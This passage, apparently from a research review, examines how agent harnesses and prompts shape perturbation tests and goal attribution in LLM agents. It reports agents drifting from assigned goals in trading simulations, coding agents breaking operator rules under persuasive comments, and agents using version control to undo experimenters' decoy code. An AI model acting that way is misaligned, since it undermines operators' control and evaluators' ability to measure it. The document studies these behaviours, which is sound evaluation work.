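Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, perturbed a game while the agent was playing it. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. By default the map contains only two fragments, so the agent has to get the third from a "rule tile" with undisclosed effects or from a hidden cell that takes energy to uncover.

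The puzzle combines four kinds of stressor:

- The agent sees only a 5 by 5 window and doesn't know all the rules.
- The environment changes. Conditions shift every 25 steps, the agent teleports every 50, and hazards can spread.
- Observations contain errors and moves sometimes fail.
- After 100 steps the agent's own actions become less reliable or more expensive.

With all of these active, five models played 50 episodes on each of three grid sizes. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful episodes in brackets:

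| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35.1) | 40% (51.1) | 26% (85.2) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23.2) | 22% (31.9) | 30% (41.7) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43.1) | 28% (37.4) | 38% (73.4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (30.8) | 42% (54.6) | 32% (52.7) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% (110.0) | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with the size of the grid. But with 50 episodes, the 95% margin of error on a success rate near 40% is about ±14 points, and first place on the smallest grid depends on a single episode. They also varied one stressor at a time with the others off, and found that some disruption seemed to help. For example, GPT-5.2 won almost every game when it teleported every 10 steps. But each point in these experiments comes from only five episodes, and three wins in five are compatible with a true rate from 23% to 88%.

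They claim that some models partly inferred two objectives nobody had given them, to use few steps and to score highly. The main example is GPT-5 mini, which used the fewest steps on every grid size and had the best score on two of the three.

The harness made this inference much easier for the models. The system prompt included "Actions have costs" and a list of the actions that consume energy, and every observation included the step count and current score. A model that economises under these conditions may be responding to the prompt. A simple test would be to remove the score and the remarks about costs, but Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't report doing this.

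The step counts also include only successful episodes, so a model that wins only on easy maps will look efficient. This could explain part of GPT-5 mini's advantage on the two smaller grids, where it won less often than the other GPT and Gemini models. The explanation is less convincing for the largest grid, where GPT-5 mini won slightly more often than GPT-5.2 in about half as many steps.

The harness may have been especially unfavourable to Qwen3. The model ran in non-thinking mode, and the prompt required a reply of exactly one action with no explanation, so it could not reason in writing before it chose. It spent an unusually large share of its early moves interacting with whatever was in front of it, which used up its energy. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka interpret this behaviour as short-sighted trial and error, though someone who saw only those moves might infer a goal of triggering objects.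 A harness that let the model write a few lines of reasoning, or keep notes on what each tile had done, might change the behaviour a lot, but every model had the same action-only prompt.

### Disguised tic-tac-toe and Nim

An experimenter can also change only a game's description and keep the underlying game exactly as hard. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe in four ways. The mildest hides the name and replaces X and O with B and W. In the magic-square version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit in a 3 by 3 grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder disguise adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. The last presents the magic-square game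 as a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

If a model only remembers good moves from familiar boards, it should play worse in disguise. If it works out how to win under the stated rules, the disguise should matter less. Nine models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent, with high reasoning effort where the provider offered it. These are the percentages of optimal moves for six of them, leaving out positions where every legal move was optimal:

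| Model | Ordinary | Magic square | Plus 5 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |

Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unaffected by the disguises, which is fair for the stronger models. But in the river story, Flash Lite lost 25 points and Qwen lost 23, well beyond the margins of error. Flash Lite beat GPT-OSS in ordinary tic-tac-toe but lost to it by 13 points in the river story, so the choice of disguise can change which model looks more robust.

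The disguises reduced performance less in Nim, where players remove stones from piles and whoever takes the last one loses. A version in which players add stones caused the largest declines, such as GPT-OSS's drop from 98.0% to 91.7%.

Rada and Lisý searched summaries of the models' reasoning for the game's name to check whether the models recognised the games. Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 25.6% of cases in the "plus 5" version, yet 99.1% of its moves were optimal. This doesn't rule out recall, since a model can recognise a game without naming it, but it is decent evidence that good play didn't depend on the familiar board, and hence that the model was pursuing a win, or at least a draw, under the rules it had read.

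The disguises made the models reason for longer. GPT-5 nano averaged 7,248 output tokens per move in the ordinary game and 15,518 in the river story, and GPT-5.4 went from 807 to 3,588. A harness that capped output at 10,000 tokens per move, for example, would probably not affect most of nano's ordinary games but would cut off many of its moves in the story. The drop would then be much larger than the 3.6 points in the table, and an observer might conclude that the model had depended on familiar boards. Rada and Lisý varied reasoning effort only in ordinary tic-tac-toe, where raising it from low to high increased nano's share of optimal moves from 73.1% to 88.0%.

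Retry logic could matter as well. When Rada and Lisý replaced the perfect opponent with one that sometimes made mistakes, GPT-OSS drew 68 games out of 100 instead of 80. It lost fewer games, 9 instead of 12, but the number that ended because it gave an illegal or unreadable move rose from 8 to 23. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent led the model into less common positions. A harness that asked again after a bad reply might remove the drop in draws altogether, but they don't report trying one.

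In the second half of the study, Rada and Lisý changed the harness. They gave GPT-5 nano, at medium reasoning effort, a memory of past games and measured how often it drew with the perfect opponent. Their first version, adapted directly from a system built for other tasks, never drew, mostly because of invalid moves and replies that the harness couldn't parse. A re-engineered version with structured messages between its parts drew 81.8% of games. Adding a review of each move after the game, and general rules extracted from those reviews, raised this to 86.8% (p = 0.018 in a one-sided test over ten runs per version).

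The same study includes a game perturbation and a large harness effect but never combines them, because the memory experiments use only ordinary tic-tac-toe. The memory finds relevant past positions by comparing their text, so, as Rada and Lisý point out, the same position in disguise would not match. An agent that had learned on ordinary boards might therefore lose the benefit of its stored examples in the river story and show a bigger drop than it would without memory. Its general rules, which it must phrase without referring to particular positions, might still carry over. The first version of the harness would show no drop, because its draw rate was already zero.

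### Crossing a perturbation with a change of harness

To test directly whether a harness alters the conclusion, researchers can run the same models on the original and the perturbed game in at least two harnesses and compare the drops in performance. No published study appears to have done this with complete harnesses in a game and used the result to infer a goal. The closest study concerns software repair.

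In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents real programs with a reported bug to fix. They perturbed each program by rewriting its code without changing what it does, for example by swapping the branches of a condition, renaming variables or inserting dead code, which never runs. Some dead code was a decoy containing a keyword from the bug report, so it would turn up when the agent searched for that word. This resembles disguised tic-tac-toe, because the appearance changes while the problem and the test for success stay the same.

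The researchers ran Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 in two harnesses, OpenCode and the simpler mini-SWE agent, on tasks from two benchmarks, giving 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. For each of the 54 tasks, every model-harness pair made 20 attempts on the original program and one on each of 20 rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 attempts. The researchers repeated the attempts on the original because an agent that fails on a rewritten version might have failed on the original too.

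The drops were small, averaging at most 6.7 percentage points, and Mahmud and colleagues found a significant drop in 6 of the 16 configurations. Success rates don't show the full effect, because the rewriting also increased token use by up to 22.9%, even in configurations where the agents fixed about as many bugs as before.

The models' robustness rankings differed between the two harnesses. On one benchmark, Qwen was among the most robust models in mini-SWE agent and the most brittle in OpenCode. If researchers had tested in only one harness, their choice of harness could have changed their conclusion about how much Qwen relies on superficial features of code. Agents also tended to be more robust in the simpler harness, so a more complex harness doesn't necessarily protect an agent from perturbations. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a joint property of the model, the harness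 and the workload.

This is the best available evidence that the interaction I can differ from zero, but a changed ranking doesn't prove it, because chance can easily reorder drops that are all within a few points of one another. If an agent solved each of the 28 tasks from the first benchmark about half the time, each average drop would have a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points from random variation between attempts. The margin for the interaction between two models and two harnesses would be about ±12 points. The real margins are probably smaller, because agents solve many tasks almost always or almost never. Still, even this many attempts are too few to reliably detect an interaction of a few points.

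Capability also complicates the comparison. Mahmud and colleagues note that strong models such as Opus 4.5 sometimes had larger drops than weaker ones, and a model that solves more of the original tasks has a score that can fall further. The perturbation wasn't exactly the same for every model, because the model behind each agent also chose the keywords for the decoys.

When a program contained too many decoys, the agents often noticed and used version control to restore the original code, so Mahmud and colleagues had to limit the number of decoys. A game agent could undo an experimenter's change in the same way if its harness gave it access to saved states or the game's files.

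The study doesn't support any claim about goals, because the agents had an explicit task throughout and the rewriting gave them no other outcome to pursue. A drop in performance means that an agent became worse at fixing bugs, not that it began trying to do something else.

Some game experiments come close to a crossed design. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) used two versions of a 5 by 5 grid, one with a known reward location and one with a random, hidden location, and three prompts of increasing specificity. Without explicit guidance, the models often revisited squares they had already explored. The experiment crosses a change of game with a change of prompt, but the second version of the game hides the reward as well as moving it, so a model could fail to find the reward because it explores poorly.

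Çağatan and Zhao changed the prompt to encourage exploration and extended the history from 2 steps to 10 while training small Qwen models in the supervisor environment. The agents explored more at first but ended up taking the same unsafe shortcut. This is evidence that changing the harness doesn't always alter the apparent goal. However, each agent's weights changed during training, so the experiment shows what training produces in different harnesses, not how one fixed model would behave in them.

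*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) tests models with two coding harnesses, Qwen Code and OpenCode, in the board games Splendor and 7 Wonders. It keeps the starting positions and opponents the same and doesn't alter the games. Qwen Code's advantage over OpenCode was 50 percentage points larger for Qwen3.8-Max than for Qwen3.8-Flash in Splendor, but 8.3 points smaller in 7 Wonders. The Splendor result comes from six matched scenarios, and Max did better with Qwen Code in all of them, but the result isn't significant after correction for four comparisons (p = 0.125). The paper presents it as a reason for replication.

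Other researchers usually vary either the perturbation or the harness and keep the other fixed. *AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupts different parts of the information an agent receives during office-style tasks, and lists its use of a single harness as a limitation. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) disguises games, adds irrelevant text, or starts a second game without clearing the first from the context, and compares each altered version with a clean one.

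Two other studies perturb the harness instead. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaces the names of actions with synonyms or meaningless tokens to test whether agents trained on recorded examples learned the task or just the wording of its commands. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) keeps games such as the prisoner's dilemma fixed and changes one detail of the harness at a time, such as the order of the actions or whether the history appears as a table or as prose. Making the same changes, one at a time, to the harness of both an original game and a perturbed one would give the missing comparison.

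For now, the claim that a harness can reverse the conclusion of a perturbation test in a game rests on combining separate lines of evidence. Harnesses change scores on unaltered games, and perturbations change scores within a single harness, but neither finding shows that the drop in score after a perturbation depends on the harness. The evidence that it can comes from the software study, from false map memories that harmed some models far more than others, and from the ways a pathfinder, a token limit or a retry rule could reduce or magnify the effect of a change.

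## Prompts that state, stress or weaken the goal

Most parts of a harness affect how well an agent can pursue a goal. The system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, can also supply the goal that an experimenter is trying to detect, as in the text grids where every prompt named the square to reach. A prompt can influence an agent's aims even without stating them. For example, the prompt's section on keys may be why the agent that Arghal and colleagues tested fetched a useless key, and the "stop and report" instruction caused agents to receive extra reminders of their task.

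A prompt might also change how hard the agent tries, which is difficult to detect because an agent that doesn't try and an agent that can't succeed may get the same score.

### Goal-directedness as the use of capability

Everitt and colleagues designed a measure to separate these cases. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

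GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀])

Here E[R] is the model's average score on a task, E[R₀] is the average score of random actions, and E[R_c] is the best average score that any policy with the same relevant capabilities could get. The result is 1 for a model that makes full use of its capabilities and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A result above 1 means the experimenter has misjudged the capabilities.

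Nobody can observe E[R_c] directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it from subtasks. They used a text simulation with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The agent could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2 cm. There were four main tasks:

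- In Information Gathering, the agent measures the blocks and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them.
- In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible.
- In Plan and Execute, it also has to build those towers, while some of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears.
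- The Combined task is Plan and Execute without the heights, so the agent has to measure the blocks first.

For Information Gathering, the subtask was to estimate the height of a single block. Everitt and colleagues recorded each model's errors, then simulated the main task by adding one of these errors to each block's true height and choosing the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. E[R_c] is the average height of the resulting towers.

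In an invented example with four blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.0 cm. Models A and B both build towers that average 16.2 cm. On the subtask, A's estimates are good enough to build a 16.8 cm tower, but B's are only good enough for 16.2 cm.

GD(A) = (16.2 − 15.0) / (16.8 − 15.0) = 0.67

GD(B) = (16.2 − 15.0) / (16.2 − 15.0) = 1

The towers are equally tall, but A isn't using all of its skill. B is doing as well as it can, so its shortfall is a capability failure.

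This only works if the subtask and the main task use the same harness. Suppose only the subtask's harness has a tool that averages readings. With the tool, B's estimates might be as good as A's, so B's score would fall to 0.67. B would appear to be pursuing the goal weakly, even though it was doing its best without the tool. If the subtask's harness were the worse one, and B's estimates there were only good enough for 15.9 cm, B would score 1.33. That score should be impossible, so it would at least reveal the mistake.

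Everitt and colleagues used much the same minimal harness throughout, but the main tasks involved longer conversations. To check whether length explained the weaker performance on these tasks, they took three Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length didn't fully explain the weaker performance. This also suggests that a controller handing out subtasks one at a time could make a model look more goal-directed.

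### How hard the models tried

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most didn't make full use of their capabilities, especially when they had to measure blocks. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

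Goal-directedness depended on more than performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to using their full abilities. GPT-4o built towers almost flawlessly when that was its only task, but did no better than the others on the whole task, so its goal-directedness was lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues counted readings on the height subtask or tested whether a model would rebuild a collapsed tower. They conclude that goal-directedness is intrinsic to a model and somewhat independent of the task. The consistency supports this, but it comes from one simulation and essentially one harness. They also excluded unfinished runs and models that failed to understand a task. A harness that reminded every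 model to keep measuring might change the order.

The test of motivational prompts covered only one model and task, Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made its performance worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below its estimated capability.

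Discouragement seems to affect models more reliably than promised rewards or threatened punishment. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short statements to tasks such as coding and summarising for five models, including GPT-4o. When the statement described the task as meaningless or the effort as futile, the models wrote less, and another model rated their effort and performance lower. Offers of rewards, threats of punishment and similar statements had mixed effects. But a model that does less after being told that effort is futile may just be treating the statement as an instruction.

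A low score can also mean that the model is fully pursuing a slightly different goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, partly because the same behaviour can fit goals of different precision, such as winning a tennis match and winning it within a set time. A model that measures each block once does badly at building the tallest tower, but may do well at building a fairly tall tower quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught models to finish promptly, and that their measure covers only the goal in the prompt. It can therefore show that a model isn't fully pursuing the stated goal, but can't identify what the model is pursuing instead.

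### Goal drift in a trading simulation

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested the reminder to maximise profits that reduced goal drift. It put four models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio and told them either to maximise profits or minimise emissions. The fastest-growing stocks belonged to heavy polluters, so an agent couldn't do both. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never instructed it to switch. For example, an agent that was minimising emissions might read that its policy was hurting pensioners.

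The weak prompt only stated the goal. The strong prompt added the reminder and instructions to invest the whole budget and completely ignore the other goal. Arike and colleagues measured drift as the share of the budget that went to goal-aligned stocks in a baseline run without pressure, minus the share under pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score would be 0.2.

With the weak prompt, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The strong prompt significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals.

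These scores probably overstate the effect of pressure under the weak prompt, because Arike and colleagues used the strong prompt for all the baseline runs. An agent with the weak prompt might have held back some money or bought a few green stocks without any pressure, and this would have counted as drift. The two prompts differed in content as well as emphasis, since only the strong one ruled out a compromise between the goals.

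Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference between the two goals came from the models' preferences or from the articles and emails, which weren't the same in both directions. The scores therefore don't show that the models prefer low emissions to profit. The researchers also found that messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value.

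In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to minimising emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most stable model and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. The same model could therefore appear the most or least faithful to its assigned goal, depending on the prompt and the test.

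Arike and colleagues suspected that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. When they replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most models drifted much less, so distance from the system prompt wasn't the main cause. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. They call this second result only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original results weren't significant.

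### Newer models

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeats the test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit, while GPT-4o mini still drifted with the same prompt. This suggests that models have improved, but the prompt was more explicit than the original strong one, and the paper doesn't test the weak prompt, which had produced the most drift in older models.

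The newer models were less reliable when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. GPT-5 mini did so only when the prompt made clear that the budget included existing investments it could sell. It had struggled with the original strong prompt, which was otherwise the same, so its apparent drift seems to have come largely from ambiguity about what the task required.

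Even a clear prompt didn't always prevent this problem. After one change of phase, Qwen wrote that profit was now its only objective, but it kept its old low-emission stocks because it had "no explicit sell orders".

The experimenters also put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user message. If a game's harness puts the rules and the objective in different places, moving the objective could therefore change which goal an agent pursues, even if the wording stays the same.

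In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found stronger signs of preferences that didn't come from the prompt. They gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and put comments in the code that argued for breaking the rule. They then reversed both the rule and the comments. Each agent completed 12 tasks per run, with ten runs per condition.

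When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It rarely broke the rule when the two were swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned some rules to protect privacy or security, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. This asymmetry could reflect values learned in training, or the comments favouring security may have been more persuasive.

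Some of this may not be drift. One comment described a mandatory legal notice, and an agent that obeyed it might have been doing what its operator would want. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the distinction between acceptable adaptation and goal drift as an open problem.

### Does a prompt-sensitive model have a stable goal?

Suppose an agent heads for whichever object the prompt names, the coin or the wall. The model may have no stable goal of its own and pursue whatever is most prominent in its context, or it may have a stable disposition to adopt the goal it is given. The agent's target changes with the prompt in both cases, so we can't tell from prompt sensitivity alone which interpretation is right.

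The two interpretations differ on what else should change the model's target. A model with a stable disposition to follow assigned goals should pursue the same goal under any clear wording, switch when its operator changes the goal, and ignore old messages or outside pressure. An irrelevant transcript or a change of phrasing should more easily divert a model with no stable goal.

In the trading simulation, GPT-5.1's behavior fits a stable disposition well. It resisted pressure, recovered from another model's drift and switched goals when the system prompt changed. Qwen3-235B usually put the system prompt ahead of the user, but it copied GPT-4o mini's drift and failed to switch goals, so its behavior is closer to that of a model with no stable goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have a consistent tendency to follow the latest instruction, but that wouldn't explain why its standard version also copied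 the drift. The right explanation probably differs between models.

GPT-5 mini doesn't fully fit either interpretation. It was faithful to its assigned goal in the trading simulation when the prompt was clear, but abandoned a rule in favour of security when coding. It may tend to follow assigned goals unless they conflict with something else it learned to value in training.

In a game, an experimenter could put the coin and the wall in opposite directions and vary which one the prompt names. If the agent goes to the named target across several wordings, even with a misleading history, this favours the view that it has a stable disposition to follow assigned goals. If a transcript of another agent running to the wall makes the agent go there even when the prompt names the coin, this suggests that it has no stable goal. If it understands the instruction to go to the wall but keeps going for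 the coin, whatever the wording or history, it may have a goal of its own.

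## How large harness effects are across many models and tasks

Most of the experiments above used a few models on one kind of task, and some researchers chose their examples because the harness made a big difference in them. Studies that cover more models and tasks often find that the harness matters little on average. But goal attribution concerns a particular model in a particular game, and the average effect across many models can be close to zero even when the harness changes each model's score a lot.

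### Six models on four safety benchmarks

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to six models directly and through three harnesses, which produced 60,112 scored answers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from four safety benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias, partly with questions that a short passage doesn't contain enough information to answer.
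- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.
- A sycophancy test asks for an opinion after the user has revealed their own, and counts an answer as safe if it resists that pressure.

The ReAct harness let the model reason and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search before answering. In the multi-agent harness, the model criticised its draft answer in a second call and could then revise it once. The map-reduce harness used one call to split the question into sub-questions, separate calls to answer them, and a final call to combine the answers.

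These are the changes in the rate of safe answers, in percentage points, compared with asking the model directly:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

### Testing whether a difference is negligible

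Equivalence testing can show that a harness makes no important difference, which a non-significant result can't. The researcher first chooses a range of differences too small to matter, then tests whether the effect is above the range's lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. If each test uses the 5% level, passing both means the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range.

Before collecting the data, Gringras preregistered a margin of 2 points, within which an effect would count as negligible. The 90% interval for the effect was −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent harness. Both effects were therefore statistically significant but negligible.

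The result for ReAct is less surprising than it sounds, because most ReAct runs were a single model call with a different prompt. The harness called the model again only after a tool call, and the models called a tool in only about a quarter of ReAct runs.

Only 4 of the 12 combinations of harness and benchmark passed the equivalence test. The average for the multi-agent harness is misleading because a loss on BBQ and a gain on TruthfulQA largely cancelled out. On BBQ, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose answers were in the passage, and rose slightly on the others. The critic had instructions to look for bias, which may have made the models too reluctant to commit to an answer.

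Gringras tested that explanation further by running 300 BBQ questions through chains of four model calls that differed only in their instructions, and the results support it. With minimal instructions, accuracy stayed within 4 points of asking the model directly. With instructions that pressed the model to check for bias, accuracy fell by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). Two harnesses with the same structure can therefore have very different effects, and a label such as "multi-agent" does not distinguish them.

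### What map-reduce leaves out

Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and splitting a question usually removed its answer options. When Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, option markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of 423 worker prompts. The final call received the whole question, along with worker answers that were mostly written without the options.

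Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt, using 200 questions and five models. This recovered 91% of the drop for Opus, 40% to 66% for DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, and none for Llama. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may have contributed to the recovery. Missing options seem to explain much of the drop for some models, but something else must explain Llama's.

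The extra calls alone probably aren't the cause. In a separate experiment, three workers each received the whole question, and another call then combined their answers. The models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice questions right this way, the same number as when asked directly.

A game harness can lose information in the same way when it delegates. For example, the Pokémon navigation tool handed control to a model without giving it the goal.

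### Opus and Llama on the same questions

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce hardly changed the average, but it moved two models a long way in opposite directions. These are the percentages of answers that resisted the user's opinion (Gringras excluded Gemini here because the provider had served a different version):

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
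| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

Opus appeared much less inclined than Llama to please the user when the models were asked directly, but there was almost no difference between them in map-reduce. The change from direct questioning to map-reduce differed by 35.6 points between the two models, which is a large interaction between model and harness.

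Llama may have improved because its workers often weren't told the user's views. Its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions for 25.8% of items, compared with 50.4% for Opus. Llama resisted the user's opinion 35.8% of the time when its sub-questions left these details out and 12.4% of the time when they included them. For Opus, the figures were 46.0% and 18.7%.

That doesn't fully explain why Opus got worse, since Opus also saw the user's opinion when asked directly. Perhaps its workers argued from the user's point of view and the final call adopted their conclusions. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the items that led a model to mention the user's views may have been the ones where it was most likely to agree anyway.

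The table also fits a simpler description: map-reduce made the models' scores more alike. The scores spanned 38 points when the models were asked directly and 16 points in map-reduce. Llama's direct score was so low that it had little room to fall. If breaking up a question makes the answer depend less on the model's own inclinations, the harness could hide a real difference between models.

### Checking the analysis with specification curves

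A researcher makes many choices when analysing results like these, and some combination of choices may produce an effect by chance. A specification curve shows how much the choices matter. The researcher repeats the analysis with every combination from a set of reasonable options and plots the results in order of size.

Gringras's main curve covers 18 analyses, one for each combination of three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly reduced the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by 27% to 49%. The multi-agent harness's small effect was significant in 15 analyses and ReAct's in 12, so the significance of both depends partly on which analysis is used.

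The curve covers only some of the 29 kinds of choice that Gringras listed in advance, and it can't reveal a bug that affects every analysis. In a side experiment with other agent frameworks, the scoring code sometimes read the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. Gringras found this bug by reading the models' raw replies rather than from the curve, and fixing it reduced the gap between two harnesses from 48 points to 15.

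Gringras built most of the main study's software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which is a possible conflict of interest. When Opus is excluded from the results, the map-reduce drop is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the effects of ReAct and the multi-agent harness are no longer significant.

### Why 0.5% of the variance can still matter

Gringras calculated that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in the answers, the model 1.5% and the harness 0.5%. A factor that explains very little of the variation can still have a meaningful effect, so the low figure for the harness doesn't mean researchers can ignore it.

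Suppose half of an agent's runs use a harness with an 80% success rate, and the other half use one with a 60% success rate. The overall rate is 70%, so the variance of the individual results is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each harness is 10 points from the average, so the variance between harnesses is 0.1² = 0.01. The harness therefore explains 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8% of the variance, even though switching harnesses changes the success rate by 20 points. The rest of the variance is between runs that use the same harness.

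Opposite effects cancel out in this measure. If a harness raises one model's score by 20 points and lowers another's by 20, the harness's own share of the variance is zero, and the whole effect counts as an interaction. In Gringras's data, the interaction between harness and benchmark explained 1.5% of the variance, three times as much as the harness alone.

The shares also depend on what the researcher includes. For example, adding a very easy benchmark would probably increase the share for benchmarks without changing any harness's effect. The four benchmarks also define a safe answer differently, so some of the 15.1% comes from these differences in definition.

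Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would distinguish the models if the harnesses and benchmarks changed. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the combined score is useless or very good.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

In programming, the harness sometimes has little effect on success rates. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that across 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points.

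The harness had more effect on token use, at least for one of these models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every harness.

Vats and Golev found a much bigger difference in cost. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
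|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

With only 50 tasks, a harness effect large enough to matter in a perturbation test could easily go unnoticed, so the similar-looking success rates aren't evidence that the harnesses are equivalent. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax runs from −18 to 0 points. For the 2-point gap with Qwen, it runs from −12 to +8.

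The 40-fold difference in tokens also calls for caution, because part of it may come from how the harnesses count. Goose reports its totals differently from the other two. With Qwen, the figures imply that Goose used roughly 700 tokens per turn and OpenCode about 26,000. Seven hundred seems too few for a harness that resends its instructions and a growing history on every turn. Vats and Golev acknowledge the difference in accounting but consider the ratio robust.

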